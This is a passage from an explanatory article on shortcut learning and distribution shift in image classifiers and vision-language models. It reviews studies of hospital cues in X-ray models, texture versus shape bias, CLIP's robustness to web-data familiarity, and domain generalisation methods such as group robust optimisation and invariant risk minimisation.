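The last row needs no X-ray at all. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other X-rays did, so simply ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's gives an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital this trick is useless, and there the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana may look like a failure to transfer medical skill, but the network had shown no more skill than that at its own hospitals. The 0.931 was inflated by the difference between them. (The Indiana figure is also imprecise, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.)

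Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it, so they also varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital and always with 5% pneumonia overall. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other, the network's scores rose on those hospitals but not in Indiana.

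Researchers repeated the mistake in a more extreme form during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many early systems learned from datasets in which all the X-rays of infected patients came from one source and all the others came from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such systems using 408 positive images, collected mainly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

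DeGrave and colleagues also edited the images. X-rays carry a small marker for the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image shifted the networks' predictions towards the class each marker came from, more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Simpler networks failed just as badly, as did networks trained on positive and negative X-rays from a single Spanish region, which the researchers had expected to be safer.

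Tests at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues unrelated to the lungs, such as the patient's position, carried over from one dataset to the other. A network that relies on these cues would keep part of its accuracy at the new hospital for the wrong reason.

Careful data collection helps somewhat. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. However, these networks can only detect the shortcuts they were built for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as a major reason a review one year into the pandemic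 found no clinically viable X-ray models.

### Texture or shape?

Grass and hospital markers are separate from the object the classifier is supposed to recognise, but a network may also rely on the wrong aspect of the object itself. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested people and convolutional networks (CNNs) on 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, one of the networks, chose it 22.1% of the time.

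The researchers blamed the training data, because a network may need only texture to classify ImageNet images. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet's test images. The researchers then redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. The patch network scored only 10% on these images. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose the shape 81% of the time.

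This was the standard account for several years, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the experiment. The "texture" also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. And people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

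Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut images into 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grids and shuffled the tiles, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
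| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The fine shuffle reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the smoothing did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence.

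However, the two tests did not weaken their target cues equally. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture might therefore also have kept much of its accuracy in the smoothing test. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods weaken cues without eliminating them.

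Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticised both approaches. When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the original mixed images and the texture in 21%, so the well-known percentages describe a minority of their answers. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images, each showing a shape or a texture on its own. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones, where 0.5 means no preference. But they had chosen categories that would be easy to recognise from either shape or texture. The new figure therefore shows that the network can use both cues about equally well, but not which one it would follow if they conflicted.

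The claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture has not held up, but the basic ResNet-50 does make little use of an object's overall layout. It kept 83% of its accuracy when the picture was cut into nine pieces and shuffled. The studies also agree that the cues a network prefers depend on its training. Burgert and colleagues found that the same kind of network relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images, where a texture such as that of a field may define the class.

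### Do vision-language models use shortcuts too?

A vision-language model is trained on far more varied images than a classifier of birds or X-rays, and not on a single task with one dominant shortcut. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined whether such models make the same kind of mistake. In one example, a person has an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

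The researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a misleading cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of these. For each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue than without it. This left 124 different shortcuts, each with one original image and ten generated ones.

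All 15 models tested scored below chance on the original images. Their scores ranged from 15.3% to 37.9%, while guessing would give 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. Scoring below chance means that something drew the models towards particular wrong answers.

For GPT-4o this is guaranteed, because the researchers selected the questions from its errors. The other models' scores are more informative. OpenAI's o3, for example, played no part in the selection but scored 29.0% on these questions and 85.5% on ordinary ones, so different models evidently share many of these errors. The scores don't show how often shortcuts mislead a model in everyday use, since the 194 accepted questions were less than 2% of GPT-4o's errors. That share may be too low, because GPT-4o did the first screening.

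Asking the models to reason step by step helped little. Warning them about misleading cues helped more, raising accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So the models could often find the right answer in the image but did not give it without the warning.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original images but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary questions. When they mixed ordinary questions into the training, it scored 64.8% on the original images and 74.5% on ordinary questions. They suggest that fine-tuning teaches models a general tendency to use the whole scene, and that the models score worse on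 ordinary questions because shortcuts usually help there.

The fine-tuning result on SpuriVerse may be partly due to a shortcut in the benchmark. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that option B is correct for more than 60% of the benchmark's questions. If the options kept their original order during fine-tuning, a model could have gained a lot by favouring B, which would also have lowered its score on ordinary questions. The untuned models' below-chance scores are harder to explain by this shortcut.

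The 15 models all date from 2025 or earlier, but more recent tests using other methods still find shortcuts. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that newer vision-language models can be markedly more susceptible to misleading context than older ones, even when they score higher on general benchmarks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that removing the images barely changed three models' scores on some tasks. Without them, Gemma4-31B still reached 100% on one multiple-choice test with a fixed layout. Scores fell by up to 60 points on tasks that required the image. Models that control robots can instead rely on the image and ignore the written instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that they kept high scores on a standard set of tasks without the instructions, because they could infer the task from the scene alone.

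*CounterCount* (2026) most resembles the cow on the beach example. It tested 16 vision-language models on pairs of images, one showing a familiar subject with the usual number of some part and the other showing it with an unusual number. Accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual images to 49.5% on the unusual ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. People remained almost perfect. The images were synthetic, and few photographs would show such subjects. As with SpuriVerse, the models did better after a warning that the count might be unusual. Directing their attention to the relevant part of the image also moved their answers towards the correct number.

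## Does training on billions of web images solve the problem?

Models trained on large web collections lose much less accuracy on shifted test sets than ImageNet classifiers do. OpenAI's CLIP was the first clear case in 2021. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6.

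The difference is larger on drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list a version of CLIP that scored 63.4% on ImageNet's test images and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. The ResNet-50 that Bartkowiak and colleagues trained did better on the ordinary images but scored only 24.4% on the sketches. This version of CLIP also has positive effective robustness, since it scored 56.0% on ImageNet-V2, where the trend for ImageNet models predicts 50.2%.

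ImageNet contains very few sketches, but the web is full of them, so CLIP may recognise a sketch of a dog because its training data included many sketches. Alternatively, training on such varied images may have produced a general ability to recognise objects, which would also work on images unlike anything on the web. If the first explanation is right, web training has only covered more kinds of images, and the problem remains for those still absent from the training data.

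### Which difference matters?

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways. It learned from captions instead of class labels, and its training set was much more varied and about 300 times as large. It was trained with a contrastive loss to match images with texts, and its users choose the wording of the labels. Fang and colleagues tested the effects of these differences separately.

Earlier work by Miller and colleagues had already ruled out size, because adding images from the same source did not change effective robustness.

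To test the effect of the captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they traced 463,622 of its training images back to their original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained some networks on these images with the captions, using CLIP's method, and others with the class labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both kinds of network followed the same trend, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

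The reverse experiment kept the varied images and dropped nearly all the language. It used 14.8 million captioned Flickr images; training on this collection does give CLIP effective robustness. The researchers first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. They then labeled 1.7 million of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and trained the network further as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

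The evidence did not support the last two explanations either. In more than a hundred experiments, changing the wording of the labels increased effective robustness only where it made the classifier less accurate overall. Contrastive methods applied to ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's advantage comes almost entirely from its training images, and that captions help mainly by allowing training on unlabelled images.

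### Removing the familiar images

That conclusion is consistent with both readings, because a more varied collection also contains more images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for such images in LAION-400M, a public web collection used to train open versions of CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

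The researchers then retrained CLIP without the LAION images most similar to the test sketches. For each sketch, they used CLIP embeddings to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left training data no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is. The researchers repeated the procedure for other test sets.

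| Test set | Accuracy with all images | Accuracy without images similar to that test set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 43.7% |

The retrained CLIP lost little accuracy on sketches compared with the advantage it kept. It scored about 30 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch than an ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy, which would score roughly 14%. This is weaker evidence of a general skill than it first seemed, because the procedure deleted only the sketches that closely resembled a test image and left many others in the training data.

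A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed a whole style of image, renditions (drawings, paintings and graphics with simplified textures), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest. By a cautious count, about 11 million renditions had remained after the 2023 deletions.

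The researchers selected 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs, trained CLIP on them, and compared it with models trained on equally large collections that included renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from each test set. The table gives average accuracy over five photographic test sets and seven sets of renditions.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Photographs | Renditions |
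|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. Putting back renditions alone was enough to restore the accuracy (second row), so the loss was not due to the many ambiguous images, such as collages, that the random selection also contained. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap. Extending this to billions of images is a reasonable guess.

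The CLIP model trained only on photographs kept its full effective robustness on shifted test sets of photographs, such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. This does not settle which interpretation is right for those test sets, because web photographs include plenty of odd angles and untidy backgrounds, and nobody has removed those from the training data. Removing them would be hard, since an unusual viewpoint is much harder to define than a drawing.

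### A known object in a style never shown for it

The two removal experiments may have given such different results because the first left sketches of other objects in the training data. CLIP might have used photographs to learn what a dog looks like and sketches of cats to learn how sketches differ from photographs, and then combined the two. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*

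They used DomainNet, a dataset of 345 kinds of object shown in photographs and five other styles. They chose 15 kinds, including bananas, lions and saxophones, and withheld them from one style at a time. For example, the training data included lions in photographs and paintings, and other animals in sketches, but no sketches of lions. The table shows accuracy on the 15 kinds in the tested style.

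| Training images | Clipart | Sketches | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Photographs and every style except the tested one | 27.4% | 30.1% | 4.8% |
| All styles, but none of the 15 kinds in the tested style | 27.6% | 28.1% | 1.7% |
| All styles, including the 15 kinds in the tested style | 36.6% | 44.3% | 51.5% |

Training on more styles helped CLIP with clipart and sketches, but it still scored 9 points lower on clipart and 16 points lower on sketches than a model trained on the exact combinations of object and style. Oddly, training on sketches of other objects did not help CLIP recognise sketches of the 15 withheld kinds of object.

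Every DomainNet sketch in the training data showed one of the other 330 kinds, so Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model may have learned that a sketch is never a lion. They replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy on the withheld kinds rose from 28.1% to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between training on photographs only and training on everything. So CLIP can combine a known object with a known style fairly well, but only if it doesn't learn from the training data that the two never go together.

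The model classified 50.7% of doodles correctly when its training data included doodles of that kind of object, and 1.7% when it did not. The researchers found that the neurons it used for doodles overlapped less with those it used for other styles, which may be why what it learned about an object from other styles did not carry over to doodles.

These were small models, trained on about half a million to ten million images, so the exact gaps may not apply to CLIP itself. Kempf and colleagues also found that CLIP consistently did better than ordinary classifiers trained on similar mixtures, and suggest its richer captions are why. This seems hard to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' finding that captions make almost no difference once the images are the same.

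### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to look for a general skill is to test models on images that are rare on the web. ImageNet-C no longer provides such a test, because blur, noise and compression errors are common in web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six artificial distortions, each at five strengths. It applies them to 273 ImageNet photos in each of 16 broad categories, such as boats, dogs and chairs, producing about 131,000 images.

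They tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of them. They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 images and had 2.5 seconds to look at each one and 2 seconds to choose a category. The practice images had different distortions from the test images, so that people could not get used to the test distortions during practice. The model in the table is EVA-G, a large vision transformer that had the highest overall score.

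| Distortion | What it does to the photo | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the photo in short, bent vertical strokes | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitch | Shifts parts of the photo sideways and separates the colours | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Lightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
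| Geometric shapes | Covers the photo with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the photo with small pieces of other photos | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Average | | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers on LAION-C. A few years earlier, people did far better than any model on distorted photos. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9% on LAION-C, while GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

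Training on web images does not guarantee a high score. One of the smaller models trained on LAION scored 36.4%, only slightly higher than EfficientNet-B3, which was trained on ImageNet alone and scored 33.2%.

The best person beat EVA-G on the mosaic, line and glitch distortions, though another model in the same family beat that person on the lines and almost equalled them on the glitches. The models' overall lead comes from the checkerboard, geometric shapes and stickers. The results for the shapes and stickers are less certain than they look, because the paper gives conflicting figures for another model. Its accuracy on the shapes is 64.4% in one table and works out at about 12% in another, and its sticker scores disagree as well. Without those two distortions, EVA-G leads the best people by 68% to 64%, entirely because of the checkerboard. The human scores are also imprecise. Each person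 saw only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the "best person" is not the same individual throughout.

How rare are these distortions on the web? Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence:

- They easily found LAION images that resemble those in ImageNet-C by searching for words such as the names of its corruptions. This shows that the older test is familiar, but not that the new one is unfamiliar.
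- Models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. But an image can be hard to classify without being rare.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of two collections' embeddings, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The third is the most direct, although it measures how different the collections are overall and cannot rule out similar images. Some probably exist, because the researchers based the glitch effect on a public program that anyone can use to make such pictures, though their version is stronger. Still, the web is unlikely to have enough photos redrawn in bent vertical strokes to teach a model to read them, and the best models classified more than half of such images correctly. This is the best evidence that web-trained models have some skill beyond the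 kinds of image they trained on.

Accuracy still rose sharply when Li and colleagues trained one large model further on more than 336,000 images with the same six distortions. It went from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics. Most of these images therefore contained enough information to classify them, but the model failed to use much of it before the extra training.

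The models may not recognise objects as people do. Their error consistency with people never exceeded about 0.45, where 1 would mean failing on exactly the same images. When LAION-C's sticker distortion was strongest, stickers covered about 92% of the object, yet some models could still name it, probably from the visible background. A boat in a distorted photo is still usually on water, so a model that relies on shortcuts such as the background can do well on LAION-C.

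### Familiar objects with one thing changed

Shortcuts like these fail when someone alters the object itself. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image-editing models to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.1% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers were the animal's normal number of legs. People who saw the pictures for two seconds were almost always right.

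The researchers made similar changes to logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards. All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On optical illusions, they averaged 78% accuracy on the classic versions and 24% on versions redrawn so that the usual answer was wrong. Across all seven kinds of image, the models averaged 17% accuracy on the counting and illusion questions, and 76% of their answers were the ones expected from prior knowledge.

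The vision-language models' image networks captured the number of legs, since a simple classifier trained on their output gave the correct number 95% of the time. The information was lost somewhere between the image network and the answer. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar subject prompts the usual answer. Instructions to rely only on the image helped very little. Examples of five-legged animals did not help at all, and o4-mini, another of the models, sometimes responded that the examples might be mislabelled.

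Memory of the web is only one source of the problem. In one test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in a pattern they had invented and changed a single cell. The models identified that cell's contents correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Newer models do better but still fail often. In *CounterCount*, the 2026 test with unusual numbers of parts, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary images but 47.5% on altered ones. The best open model in the comparison, Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6% on the altered images. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Vo and colleagues, because *CounterCount* offered four possible answers to each question and many of its edits were larger than one extra leg. Without the four options, average accuracy on the altered images was about three points lower, at 46.8%.

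When a part was missing, the models still gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with between 22% and 36% of the time when there were extra parts. Calling a parrot an "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognising the subject from the picture. The main tests ran without step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on in four of the models raised their accuracy by only about 4 points. The tests do not include the strongest models of late 2026.

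It is also unclear whether larger models will solve this. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images rose with model size in every family of open models except Gemma 3. But in the two open families that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger models tended to be less accurate and more likely to give the usual answer.

### Wider familiarity or a general skill?

The strongest evidence that web training helps mainly by making more kinds of images familiar comes from an experiment that removed whole styles from the training data and measured the effect. Li and colleagues tested existing models on LAION-C without changing the training data, so their case for a general skill depends on how rare the distortions really are in that data. The style experiment covers one large, well-defined change, and it may exaggerate the role of familiarity for smaller changes, such as a new camera angle.

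A further experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in 2024 suggests that both readings are partly right. They added increasing numbers of renditions, such as drawings, to collections of photographs of different sizes. The more photographs a collection had, the fewer renditions CLIP needed to reach a given accuracy on them, so CLIP does learn something from photographs that carries over to drawings. But adding a small number of renditions raised that accuracy more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

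On this evidence, a model trained on web images should cope best with a new kind of image when the web contains at least some examples of that kind, even if they show other objects. Altered objects, such as a three-legged chicken, pose a different problem. The photo's style is familiar, and the model easily recognises the chicken. More web images would not obviously help it handle the third leg, since nearly all the chickens in them have two.

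## Which training methods improve accuracy under unseen conditions?

Researchers have proposed many methods for training classifiers to handle distribution shift, and each depends on an assumption about what the old and new conditions have in common. When that assumption holds, a method can raise accuracy on the hardest cases by tens of percentage points. But in broad comparisons, few methods have clearly beaten ordinary training, which minimises the average penalty over the training images.

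### A limit on every method

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error under new conditions. Suppose training picks a two-label classifier h from a set of candidates, such as all the possible weight settings of one network. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

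An ordinary test set measures the old error. Half of the distance d is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidates, between how often the two disagree on old images and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single candidate achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate with that lowest total error, λ. On new images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is higher on new images than on old ones by at most half of d. On old images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. With an old error of 5%, half of d equal to 10% and λ equal to 4%, the new error is therefore at most 5% + 10% + 4% = 19%.

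Researchers can estimate the distance from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance. Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. For networks of that kind, half the distance d between the two hospitals is therefore almost 1, and the bound is useless because it allows an error of 100%. A network may still do well at the second hospital, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

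Measuring λ, the lowest combined error that any candidate classifier can achieve on the old and new conditions, requires labels from the new conditions. Suppose the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped but the images still look the same. A classifier that labeled 90% of the old images correctly would then mislabel 90% of the new ones. Every candidate's two error rates would add up to 1, so none could do well on both.

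*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no algorithm can guarantee accuracy on new data just because the new inputs are close to the training inputs and the labels stay the same. In its simplest example, the data are points on a line, and each candidate classifier cuts the line in two. The training points lie at odd positions and are all labeled "no", while the new points lie at even positions and should all be labeled "yes". The two sets are so closely interleaved that the distance between them is tiny, and no point changes its label. Yet a classifier that fits the training points gets almost every new point wrong.

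An algorithm that answered "yes" at the even positions would succeed here but fail if the new points were also "no", and it would have the same data in both cases. Ben-David and colleagues proved that neither a small distance between the training data and the new data nor the existence of a rule that works under both conditions is enough to guarantee success. An algorithm without labelled examples from the new conditions needs both.

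### Altered images and built-in symmetry

Data augmentation trains a network on randomly altered copies of its images, such as mirrored, cropped or recoloured versions, with their labels unchanged. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) also lists blends of two images and changes made by generative models. The method relies on alterations that preserve the correct label and resemble the shift in conditions the network will face. Randomly recolouring the ground would make green useless as a cue for cows but would not help with an unfamiliar camera angle.

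A designer can instead build the assumption into the network. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) modified a modern convolutional network to apply each filter in four orientations with the same weights. Rotating an image by 90 degrees then only rearranges the features the network computes. They trained the original and modified networks from scratch on nine datasets, and the modified network was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average. Adding rotated images to the original network's training data lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points.

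Building symmetry into a network seems to substitute for training data. The advantage it gave shrank by almost 10 points for every tenfold increase in training images. When the networks with and without built-in symmetry had both first trained on ImageNet, the one with it did 2.8 points worse.

The modification did not make networks especially resistant to distribution shift either. Hölzl and colleagues trained networks on pets, tissue slides and scenes, then tested them on other datasets of similar images. The modified version led by 15.3, 2.3 and 1.5 points, compared with 15.2, 1.8 and 2.7 points on ordinary test images.

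### Correcting a known shortcut

If someone has labelled the groups in the training data, such as water birds on land, training can minimise the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_f \; \max_g \; L_g(f)$$

Here L_g(f) is classifier f's average penalty on group g. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, the method that raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 63 points. It assumes that new data will be a different mixture of the same groups. If no group has an average penalty above 0.3, no mixture of them can either, but this limit doesn't apply to groups missing from the training data.

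*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the usual procedure for weighting groups during training. Each group has a weight that rises while the group's loss is high, and every training step uses the weighted losses of all the groups. The network also needs a strong penalty on large network parameters or an early stop to training, so that it doesn't memorise the few images in the rare groups.

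Last-layer retraining takes much less computation. An engineer keeps the rest of the network fixed and retrains only the final weights on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The method is based on the assumption that the network's embedding already contains the right features and that only the final weights rely too heavily on the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender tested both methods with very little data. For most tasks they had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group. They trained ResNet-18 networks (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) in the ordinary way and then tried to correct them.

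They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation, which uses an image generator to alter each picture just enough to change the network's answer. A teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. For example, if only the watermark on a photo of a smiling person has changed, the altered photo joins the training set with its original label. The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies.

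| Task (and shortcut) | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group robust optimisation | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue (hospital) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

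The counterfactual method did best on all five, but it was the only one with a teacher. In these experiments the teacher was a second network, trained on data without the shortcut, which stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped develop the method. On another version of the tumour task, where the shortcut affected only one of the two classes, the counterfactual method brought no improvement, while the two older methods gained about 6 points.

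Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training set. The networks already classified nearly all of these correctly, leaving almost no error to correct. On the follicle data, however, the network still misclassified many of the 93 images per group used for retraining, and the method gained 10 points. The study is therefore good evidence that these methods need more than a handful of exceptions, but weaker evidence about which method is best when there are many.

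Someone also has to identify the groups. Delzer and Bender tried to find them automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. This worked well for the squares, but in one rare group of the smiling photos only 20% of the labels were right, and the clustering produced no usable groups for the blond-hair photos. The counterfactual method needs the teacher but not group labels.

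### Learning what stays the same across environments

Other methods require only a record of which environment each training image came from, such as a hospital or a country. Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to use features for which the same classifier works best in every environment. Suppose two countries each supply as many images of cows as of camels. In the first, 95% of cows stand on grass and 95% of camels on sand, while in the second both figures are 80%. The odds that an animal on grass is a cow are 19 to 1 in the first country and 4 to 1 in the second, so no single weight on the background is best in both, whereas the animal's shape is equally reliable in each.

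In its usual practical form, the method minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \alpha \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w} \bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

where L_e is the average penalty in environment e, and w multiplies all the classifier's scores. The squared term is zero when no small change to w would lower the penalty in that environment, and α sets how much this matters. If 95% of cows stood on grass in both countries, the method would have no reason to reject the background.

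Alignment methods such as CORAL instead aim to reduce the distance term of the bound. They train a network to produce embeddings with similar statistics in every training environment, on the assumption that this similarity will extend to a new one. However, alignment can also remove information needed to recognise the object, which would increase λ.

Most methods designed for unseen conditions beat ordinary training on toy tasks such as digits with misleading colours, according to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested such methods on more realistic data in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a test system with seven datasets and nine training methods, which trains a model on some environments and tests it on another. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results on every dataset. In the version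 published in 2021, they report that no method in DomainBed beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under the same conditions.

Later methods have done slightly better. The table shows results listed in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. OfficeHome contains images of household and office objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita uses Beery and colleagues' camera-trap photos. The newer method SAGM looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly.

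| Training method | Network | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| CORAL | ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |
| SAGM | ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 69.4% | 48.8% | 43.2% | 61.9% |
| Ordinary | Small vision transformer | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% | 61.9% |

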